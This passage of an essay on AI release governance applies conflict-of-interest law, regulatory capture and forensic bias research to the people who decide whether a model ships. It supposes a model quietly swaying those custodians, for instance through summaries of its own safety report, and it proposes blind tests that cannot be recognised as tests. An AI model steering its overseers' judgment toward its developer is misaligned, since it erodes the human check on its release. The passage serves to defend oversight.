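Disclosure helped in some later experiments. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced biased advice when recipients could penalize the adviser. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, advisers were more likely to decline it if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias among advisers who were conscious of a professional duty to put clients first. These results favor disclosing a custodian's conflicts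 early, to a board that can give the decision to someone else, rather than to the public after the release.

Disclosure rules also depend on people recognizing what influences them, and doctors are poor at this. In 2001, Michael Steinman and colleagues published a survey of 105 doctors in training at a US hospital program. Of these, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. This difference is an example of the bias blind spot. The survey did not measure prescribing, so some of the 61% may have been right about themselves.

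Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched payments from drug companies with the Medicare prescriptions of 279,669 US physicians for four heavily promoted drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who had received a single meal linked to a drug had higher odds of prescribing it over its alternatives. The odds were 18% higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Physicians who received more meals prescribed the promoted drug even more.

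The meals may not have caused all of this, because sales representatives may prefer to visit doctors who already like their product. Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller (2021) addressed this by following the same doctors over time. Prescriptions rose in the months after a payment, with no sign of a rise beforehand. The doctors also began choosing slightly less effective drugs, but the difference was probably too small to matter to patients.

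A stronger rule seems to have reduced the influence. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 academic medical centers that restricted visits by drug representatives. The average market share of promoted drugs there fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3%, relative to a comparison group of doctors elsewhere. This drop of about a twelfth is modest, but even a small shift can matter when a custodian is close to the threshold for halting.

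### Waivers for a White House adviser

Section 208 allows the official who appointed someone to waive a conflict if the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. Waivers exist because the people who understand an industry often have money in it, as the US government's adviser on AI in 2025 did.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency that year and remained a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. He worked part-time as a special government employee, a status for people who serve up to 130 days a year. The White House granted him a conflict-of-interest waiver for cryptocurrency in March and another for AI in June.

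Before the March waiver, Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House reasoned that the stakes he kept were too small to matter because they were less than 3.8% of his investments. Fortune (2025) reported that the crypto custody firm BitGo made up about 2.5% of his assets, and Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software, made up 1.1%.

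It is hard to judge temptation from a percentage alone. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% is $38 million. Wealth is a fair consideration, since a gain of a few million dollars may tempt a billionaire less than it would tempt a civil servant. But outsiders could not judge how much was at stake, and Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics to reveal the total.

When the AI waiver appeared online, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was divesting his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. He and his firm kept many others. TheWrap describes a review by The New York Times that counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The Times said his public filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of his sales. Meanwhile, Sacks helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI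 laws.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His lawyers accused the Times of ignoring that guidance, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*.

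Both sides could be partly right. Sacks may have lost money by taking the job, and his policies may also have raised the value of what he kept. Outsiders cannot tell without the values and sale dates of his assets. The ethics office's role in the March waiver is also unclear. According to Warren, the document states that the White House consulted the office but that the decision belonged to the White House. The White House was therefore deciding on its own adviser's conflict of interest. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced a bill that would require the ethics office to agree to such waivers and would make the adviser's financial disclosures public (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). An AI company could similarly prevent executives from waiving the conflicts of custodians they appointed.

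A waiver dispute can also distract from a simpler disagreement about an adviser's judgment. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, said that Sacks's judgment was a bigger problem for him than Sacks's conflicts, because Sacks ignored public safety. Someone who holds that view would oppose the same policies from an adviser with no investments, and conflict rules can't settle who is right about them.

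Sacks left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science and technology council, Reuters reported. The council is a federal advisory committee. The U.S. Code has a looser test for special government employees on such committees, which lets the government excuse a conflict if its need for the person's services outweighs the potential for harm. Hashim reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (November 2026) that two of the three directors of a pro-AI advocacy group were senior executives at Craft Ventures, a kind of tie that does not appear in a count of someone's shares.

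### Dependence and attachment

Conflict rules mostly define an interest as money, family or a job. Under section 208, an official who used an AI model for every memo, and asked the model how the government should regulate it, would have nothing to declare. The general test for judges is broad enough to cover dependence on a model or fondness for it, but it does not apply to the staff of an AI company.

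There is a good case for extending the rules to AI influence. They exist because people cannot reliably report their own bias, which is as true of AI influence as of money. A company can also check its logs for a custodian's exposure to a model. US law already requires drug companies to report the meals they buy for doctors, many of which cost less than $20. Relying on a model every day for a year could plausibly affect a custodian's judgment more than one of these meals affects a doctor's, although nobody has compared the two.

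The objection to recusing people who use a model is that rules about money work because plenty of qualified people have no money at stake, whereas nearly everyone who understands frontier models uses them. Suppose a company has 30 people who could competently rule on a release, and 28 of them use the model every day. Recusing every user leaves two, and those two may know the least about how the model behaves, since regular users learn where its work is incomplete and which of its claims are unreliable. Divestment has no equivalent either. A custodian can sell shares, but can't remove any influence from a year of reading the model's summaries.

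Courts have faced cases in which every available judge had a conflict of interest. In 1980 the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could cancel pay raises for federal judges, although every federal judge, including the justices, had a stake in the answer. It relied on the rule of necessity, under which a judge with a conflict may decide a case if every possible replacement has the same conflict. The Federal Judicial Center's guide to disqualification covers this rule and the need to balance a judge's duty to withdraw against the duty to decide. An AI company could invoke the rule too easily, though, because it can prevent the shortage that the rule addresses by keeping some of its qualified staff away from a model. The courts had no such option, since every federal judge receives a federal salary.

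A narrower extension would restrict particular contacts with the model but not ordinary use. Judges already have similar rules. They must withdraw if they have private knowledge of disputed facts, and they generally may not discuss a case with one side while the other is absent. As suggested earlier, a custodian would hand the ruling to someone else if they had read the model's summary of its own safety report before the report itself, or had asked the model whether it should be released. If nobody else could take over, the custodian would put the whole exchange on file so that the testers could respond to it. Using the model to write code would require only disclosure.

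Attachment to an AI system is harder to write rules about, because it doesn't appear in any log and because concern for the system's welfare may be justified. A rule that removed everyone who voiced such concern would exclude people on one side of a real moral question. A company could reasonably ask a custodian to step aside if they said they would refuse to shut the model down whatever the evidence, because they have already decided the case.

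The narrower rule is also much easier to follow. A large company could do without having four or five qualified people see a model's account of itself for a few weeks, but keeping them away from the model altogether for a year would probably make them worse at judging it.

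## How regulators come to share the view of those they regulate

A regulator who owns no shares in an industry and wants no job there can still come to see things as the industry does. Conflict-of-interest rules would not catch this form of regulatory capture. Economists first attributed capture to self-interest. A later explanation, that regulators sincerely adopt an industry's outlook, is closer to how a model could influence a custodian.

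### Capture by interest and capture by culture

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries obtain regulation that benefits them by giving politicians votes and money. They usually want protection from new competitors rather than cash subsidies, because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since the board was created in 1938. Industries tend to get the regulation they want because a few firms each have a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to organize against them.

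Stigler's theory remains the standard account of capture by interest, in which regulators favor an industry because they gain from doing so, but it was too sweeping. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of its publication, and had by then imposed many environmental rules that industry opposed.

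The legal scholar James Kwak describes a second route, which he calls cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), he argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they identify with, look up to, or know.

Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Kwak gives an example from 2010, when staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank. When a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," even though they worked for a different agency that regulated the bank.

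Status has a similar effect. In another experiment, researchers labeled some players "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. People offered these players more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had high status before the 2008 financial crisis, with wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists.

People dislike disappointing someone they have a relationship with. After meeting US Treasury officials in 2009, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". He had gained nothing except the conversation and some cookies, but he came away with more sympathy for the officials.

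These experiments did not involve regulators, and Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. Financial regulators also had intellectual reasons for trusting markets, and presidents appointed some of them because they already held that view. He argues that when a question is technical and the evidence is mixed, people rely on the views of those they trust.

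Cultural capture is also harder to reverse than capture by money, which a better offer would undo. A regulator who has absorbed an industry's outlook can't easily tell where their opinions came from, and the safety chief in the invented case has the same difficulty. All three of Kwak's mechanisms could also work in a model's favor, since staff may think of it as a colleague, know that it outscores them on tests, and talk to it every day.

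### What it takes to prove capture

People often allege capture on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They set three requirements for anyone who claims that it has happened:

1. Give an account of what the public interest required, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
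2. Show that policy moved away from that and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations skip at least one of these steps. A common one is that an industry must have secured a rule because it benefited from it, but every rule benefits somebody. Stigler's own evidence has this weakness. He found that in the early 1930s, US states set stricter weight limits for trucks where rail routes were shorter and trucks competed more with railroads. He took this as a sign of the railroads' power. Carrigan and Coglianese relay Carpenter's alternative explanation that states with long rail routes may have had fewer people. Heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there, so a state that cared only about safety could have chosen the same limits.

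Another often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railroad regulator, predicting that it would come to take the "railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss object that the letter shows what one interested observer expected, not what the regulator later did.

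Proving capture does not settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, and strong if the public is not. They think weak capture is fairly common, and that critics too often treat it as a reason to abolish a regulator that could have been repaired.

Some scholars would put the burden of proof on those who deny capture. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, argues that people should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies that the regulated companies proposed. This resembles the presumption of undue influence over a will. It would identify more captured agencies, but it would also wrongly count an agency as captured when the companies' proposals happened to be right.

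The two standards are useful for different purposes. Carpenter and Moss's standard suits accusing officials or dismantling an agency, but it is too demanding as a condition for taking precautions, especially against AI influence, because it requires intent. A model could tilt an official's view toward its developer without anyone at the company intending it, and this would not be capture under their definition.

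### What happens when regulators take jobs in industry

Capture by interest is easier to measure than capture by shared views, because job changes leave records. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million US patent applications to the examiners who ruled on them and to those examiners' later jobs. Many examiners leave for better-paid work at law firms that file patent applications. These examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

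Better applications probably don't explain why the firms that hired examiners received extra patents. The patent office assigns applications to examiners within each specialty almost at random, and the extra patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, as if keeping several options open, and they were most lenient in years when firms were hiring. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies explicit deals, because an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

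Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tracked 336 of them across 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues while at the SEC. Joining a firm in the top quarter for such work, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases and a greater likelihood that the lawyer had charged the chief executive.

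The two results may differ because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC can judge a government lawyer by how hard they fight, so being tough can help the lawyer get hired. A firm that files patents has less reason to value an examiner who keeps rejecting its applications. But the SEC study covers only cases that the agency had already decided to bring, so it would miss any lawyer who helped a future employer by never opening a case. deHaan and colleagues did find some weaker enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

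Influence can also continue after someone leaves an agency. When the SEC questions a company's filing, the company may have to amend it. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than those that used other lawyers. The effect came mainly from lawyers who had left the SEC recently, which suggests that they benefited from knowing the staff as well as the rules.

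A government evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to find dangerous flaws if the company hires people who find them, and a reason to be lenient if it hires people who are easy to work with or know the right officials. Knowing which evaluators each company has hired, and how strict they had been, would help show which incentive is stronger.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest banks in the United States. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had not done better. Beim delivered his report in 2009.

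Beim found that many examiners saw problems but did little about them. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), managers made decisions by consensus and sent findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. Examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture* quotes Beim's finding that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

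Examiners who worked inside the banks also relied on good relationships with bankers to get information, and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. They were probably right in the short run, since a bank may be slower to give documents to an examiner who annoys it. But an examiner who always avoids annoying the bank may not act on the problems those documents reveal.

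One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior officers asked him to take it out but gave no argument for doing so, and that he refused.

The New York Fed then hired more specialist examiners. One of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The Fed fired her in 2012, after seven months, and denied that the finding was the reason. She sued, and a judge dismissed the case on legal grounds. She had secretly recorded many of her meetings, and when the recordings became public in 2014, they revived the complaint Beim had made five years earlier.

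Beim provides good evidence of deference, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Examiners can come to fear contradicting a superior without any influence from a bank, and a single supervisor's remark is no better as proof than Olney's letter. Dudley did not need proof of capture to act, though, because if examiners keep quiet about what they find, the agency has a problem whatever the cause.

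### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it doesn't employ enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees act on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, checked designs against the FAA's requirements while Boeing continued to pay them.

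The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes a sensor failed and set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS seem unremarkable. If MCAS had been treated as a new system, the FAA might have required pilots to train in a simulator, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, CBS News reported. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, said that Boeing staff agreed at a 2013 meeting never to discuss MCAS outside the company. Boeing gave the FAA a massive amount of data but did not point out that MCAS was new.

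In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had withheld the test result from the FAA, its customers and 737 MAX pilots. According to Business Jet Traveler, no rule required Boeing to share it.

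The House committee found several cases in which authorized representatives failed to tell the FAA about safety problems. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

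These failures had two causes. An FAA engineer who never saw the 10-second result had sound judgment but bad evidence, and a disclosure rule would have helped. A manager who heard the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing had the evidence, so the manager's judgment is in question. The Boeing case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than the New York Fed case does, because what the public needed was fairly clear and there is evidence of what Boeing intended. But much of that evidence concerns concealment, and a company has less need to hide things from a regulator it has fully captured.

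Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Fortune (2020) noted that the committee's Republican leaders took issue with it. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA welcomed the scrutiny but replied that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". Boeing and FAA officials had concluded that the design complied with the regulations. DeFazio answered that it was "compliant and not safe". In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more say over who represents the agency.

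### Evaluators and officials who depend on AI companies

According to Kwak, cultural capture is more likely when regulators resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, when the industry has high status and a purpose that regulators admire, and when the questions are technically complex. AI seems to meet all of these conditions. Evaluators and company researchers often trained together, and many share the goal of making AI safe. This makes capture plausible but, like Olney's letter, doesn't prove it.

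Outside evaluators also need the companies' permission. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, depended on access that Anthropic granted. A company that dislikes an evaluation can decline to take part in the next one. This matters even if the company threatens no one, because evaluators without access can't warn the public. Like the examiners at the banks, evaluators may decide that they have to keep a friendly tone to see the documents.

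Anthropic plans to have evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has tried this (a later section covers OpenAI's attempt). These evaluators are in much the same position as bank examiners. They can see far more than someone reading a finished report, including any equivalent of the 10-second test, but they also get to know the people they are assessing, for example by eating lunch with them. At the banks, good access did not help much when examiners were reluctant to use what they found.

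Officials depend on companies for expertise too, and increasingly for tools. Kwak cites work by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which interest groups overwhelm a regulator with complex submissions that it must consider. In 2003 one US banking regulator received more than 2,700 letters about two proposed rules. AI makes such letters much easier to write, and officials who have to read them will be tempted to ask a model for a summary. If the letters concern AI rules, the model's developer may have written one of them.

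Lobbyists have to win over officials one at a time, but a single model could advise a whole ministry. If its summaries of letters to the ministry slightly favored its developer's arguments, even officials who had never met a lobbyist would all lean toward the developer's view. The ministry could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, or by having people read a random sample of the letters before anyone sees a summary.

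### Whether safety warnings protect the companies that give them

In 2026 critics accused AI companies of using safety to influence regulation in their favor. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big US companies were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models were reducing their commercial advantage. The developers of many of these models publish the weights, so anyone can run them. Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will want rules that keep such rivals out.

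In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. Companies can also point out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have urged the whole industry, including their own companies, to slow down.

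The reply about start-ups is reasonable, because a company trying to keep out new competitors would not normally ask for them to be exempt. It is less convincing for large rivals that publish their models' weights, because they would find some safety rules much harder to follow. For example, a company can monitor how people use a model it runs on its own computers, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. A slowdown would cost the leading companies money, but it could also preserve their lead.

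Timing is weak evidence against the companies. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic existed or had Chinese competitors, which suggests the concern is sincere. But sincerity doesn't show that a particular proposal is fair, because company leaders, like other people, find it easy to believe what suits them. The same applies to opponents of the rules. Sacks and his firm had stakes in AI, and a developer of cheap open models gains if governments don't regulate those models.

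Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is the hardest to meet here. To show that a restriction on open models serves the companies at the public's expense, a critic has to show how dangerous those models are, which is what the two sides disagree about. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. Officials can make more progress by asking whether each proposed rule would bind the company that proposed it as tightly as its rivals, whether a cheaper rule would reduce the risk as much, and whether people with no financial stake in it also support it.

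### Remedies and their limits

Rotation moves regulators to a different company every few years, before relationships become too comfortable. It does less to counter the influence of status and identity, because an examiner who admires the bankers at one bank will also admire those at the next. If capture can set in within three weeks, as Beim's supervisor thought, rotation every three years is also too slow to prevent it. Rotation also reduces expertise, and because only a handful of companies build frontier models, an evaluator would soon run out of unfamiliar ones. Rotating evaluators between developers would at least let them notice when one company's idea of a normal test result is unusual.

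A long ban on working for industry has a similar drawback. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results don't justify one, because it could discourage talented people from becoming examiners and remove a reason to work hard. That risk is probably greater in AI, where companies pay far more than governments. An agency could instead take evaluators off any case involving a company they are discussing a job with.

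In-house expertise makes a regulator less dependent on what companies choose to explain. But expertise isn't sufficient. In the case of the 737 MAX, FAA managers overruled experts who objected. An agency that hires AI specialists should also decide how to handle disagreements between them and its leaders. At a minimum, it could require managers who overrule a specialist to write down why. Where the experts come from also matters. ProMarket describes a count of the SEC's enforcement lawyers in 2019 that found only five who had represented shareholders suing companies. An AI agency that recruited only from the leading developers would have a similar gap.

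Independent funding removes a more obvious pressure. The US Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from the institutions it oversaw, and Kwak writes that it seemed to attract them with the promise of lax regulation. AI companies could pay for evaluations through a compulsory levy, with a public body choosing the evaluator. The companies would still bear the cost, but they couldn't take their money to someone gentler. This would do nothing about access, which would need a legal right to inspect. (A later section covers the laws on audits and external review.)

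Regulators can hear much more from industry than from the public. In early 2011, the head of the US agency that regulates derivatives said that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had probably been with larger institutions or corporations. Kwak suggests addressing this imbalance by appointing a public advocate, an official who would argue the public's side in regulatory proceedings. Another proposal, called tripartism, would give an outside organization full access to the regulatory process and the right to enforce the rules itself. Several organizations would compete for the role, making it harder for an industry to win over the one that held it.

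Critics can be heard without having influence. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that liberalization was making the financial system less stable. Senior officials criticized him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy. An advocate on AI would need more than a chance to speak, such as the power to demand a company's test results and to make the regulator answer each objection in writing before a model is released.

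## How to test whether a decision-maker's judgment has shifted

Vetting, conflict rules and rotation can make it less likely that a custodian's judgment has shifted, but they don't show whether it has. Psychologists who study advice have a simple way to measure a shift. They ask someone for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and ask again. The weight of advice is how far the person moved toward the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

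weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a custodian puts the chance that a new model would do serious harm at 30%. The model's own analysis gives 10%, and the custodian then revises the estimate to 16%. The custodian has moved 14 of the 20 points toward the model's figure, so the weight on the model's advice is 0.7. A weight of 0 would mean the custodian had ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean they had adopted it fully.

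### Why a high weight does not prove undue influence

Most people move less than this custodian did. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.48 when the researchers' description of the adviser suggested good advice, and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. That description was the only factor that independently predicted the weight. A custodian who has heard that a model outscores human experts may therefore trust it more even on questions it answers badly.

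However, a weight of 0.7 on the model's estimate could also be too low. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight depends on how accurate each one is. Two equally accurate estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the custodian is typically off by 10 points and the model by 5, the best weight on the model's estimate is 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

People often benefit from giving AI advice a lot of weight. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who saw recommendations from two AI systems gave them a combined weight of 0.65 and their own first forecast 0.35. Final forecasts in the experiment were more accurate on average than first ones. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with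 help from seven artificial advisers. They then compared how participants used each piece of advice with the best use they could have made of it. Participants gave their own judgments too much weight, even when they knew how accurate they and the adviser were. They lost the most accuracy with the better advisers.

Nobody can do the same calculation for a release decision, because a new model has no record of estimating its own dangers. But a company can still check whether a custodian tells good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates this ability from how often someone follows the advice. Two custodians might each follow a model's advice 80% of the time, but one rejects the 20% that is wrong, while the other rejects 20% at random.

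The measure also fails when a custodian and a model agree from the start, because the distance between their answers is zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that researchers cannot infer reliance in such cases. A custodian who has absorbed a model's outlook over a year would often agree with it, and so would seem not to rely on it.

### Recording judgments before contact with the model

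Mitchell and colleagues suggest one design, in which the custodian records a judgment before seeing the model's. Forensic laboratories have experience with this, because examiners often know things about a suspect that should not affect how they read a fingerprint. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the error came partly from circular reasoning, in which examiners let the suspect's print guide what they see in the print from the crime scene.

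*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

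*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print, and records what it shows and how confident they are, before seeing the suspect's print. They may then revise the first analysis within limits. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or ask a second examiner who doesn't know the first examiner's conclusions to review any change to a confident judgment.

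The safety chief in the invented case could do the same by reading the testers' report, writing down an estimate and a confidence level, and only then opening the model's summary. If the chief was confident in a risk estimate of 3% and lowered it to 1% after reading the summary, someone who had not seen the summary would review the change.

Recording an initial judgment makes a later shift visible but does not prevent it. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave 252 people who work on death investigations four cases of a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but some received background information suggesting suicide and others received information suggesting homicide. Participants reached 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide with the suicide background, and 10 of suicide and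 181 of homicide with the homicide background. Participants who had recorded an opinion from the autopsy alone changed it 45.4% of the time after learning the background.

Many of those changes may have been reasonable. A photograph of a wound often cannot show who fired the gun, so investigators need to know what happened. Some forensic examiners defend the use of context, saying it makes them more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modeled how forensic decisions lead to convictions. He found that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners accept a match on weaker evidence. A model's summary may also mix relevant information, such as a useful explanation of a test, with irrelevant information, such as a reassuring phrase.

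People also change their minds without any influence. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on fingerprint pairs they had judged seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". If custodians are about as consistent, about one in ten of their judgments would change on a retest even if nothing had influenced them.

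Recording an early judgment can itself bias the final one. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, cite an experiment in which giving a tentative verdict affected the final verdict of students acting as jurors. They also asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would review the evidence in a child abuse case. Fewer than a third chose the order that the unmasking method recommends, which starts with the video of the child's interview. Some preferred to start with the transcript because the child's visible emotions might sway them. People at an AI company could similarly disagree about whether its custodians should start with the raw test results or the testers' interpretation.

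The biggest weakness of this design is that a custodian's judgment may already have shifted, like that of the people in the face and dot experiments, before the custodian records anything. A company could get a baseline by having new custodians judge a set of old cases when it hires them, then have them judge the same cases again each year. If their answers changed, something had influenced their judgment, although it might be experience.

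### Comparing custodians with unexposed reviewers

An unexposed reviewer judges the same case without having used the system or its output. To test how a model's summary affects risk estimates, a company could recruit 20 qualified people, give all of them the full safety report, and also give the summary to 10 of them chosen at random. If those 10 rate the risk lower on average, by more than chance would explain, the summary lowered their estimates, whether or not they noticed.

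*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) shows why it is necessary to compare decisions made with and without AI advice. Participants decided how much money to give to charity after a conversation with an AI adviser, a conversation with a human adviser, or no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but donations did not differ among the three groups. When the researchers asked the AI what it would do, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. They could not have learned from the AI's own choice, or from people's preference for its advice, that the advice had no detectable effect on donations.

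A panel is less informative about a single custodian, because experts often disagree. In an earlier test by Ulery and colleagues, at least 90% of fingerprint examiners agreed on whether to declare a match for only 73% of the pairs that really matched, and on whether to rule out a match for only 56% of the pairs that didn't. A safety chief who differs from the panel may just be at one end of a normal range.

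Unexposed reviewers may also differ from custodians in other ways, because a company can't easily assign a year of daily use at random, as it can a summary. People who have avoided a model for a year may distrust AI or know less about it, and either could explain why they rate its risks differently.

It is also hard to keep reviewers unexposed. Random similarity scores swayed participants in the simulated facial recognition searches when they believed the scores came from software. A risk score that the model contributed to the full report could still influence a reviewer who never opens the summary, as could a colleague who repeats the model's explanation. The reviewer and the custodian would then agree because the model had influenced both of them, and comparing their judgments would not reveal that influence.

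### Planting cases with known answers

A company can also plant cases whose answers it already knows. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this. Its quality staff submit blood with a known alcohol concentration under invented names, and register their own fingerprints in a local police database under aliases. Police officers let them submit requests in the officers' names. Between 2015 and 2018 the center submitted 973 such samples and completed 901. Analysts recognized only 51 as tests.

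Disguising the tests matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made errors more often on disguised samples than on declared tests. Human custodians may recognize a test much as models do, and this may affect the results in a similar way.

Airports have had trouble making their tests realistic. Their software inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, and managers use the results to identify screeners who need more training. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. About 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, so a screener could score well by learning to spot bad image editing.

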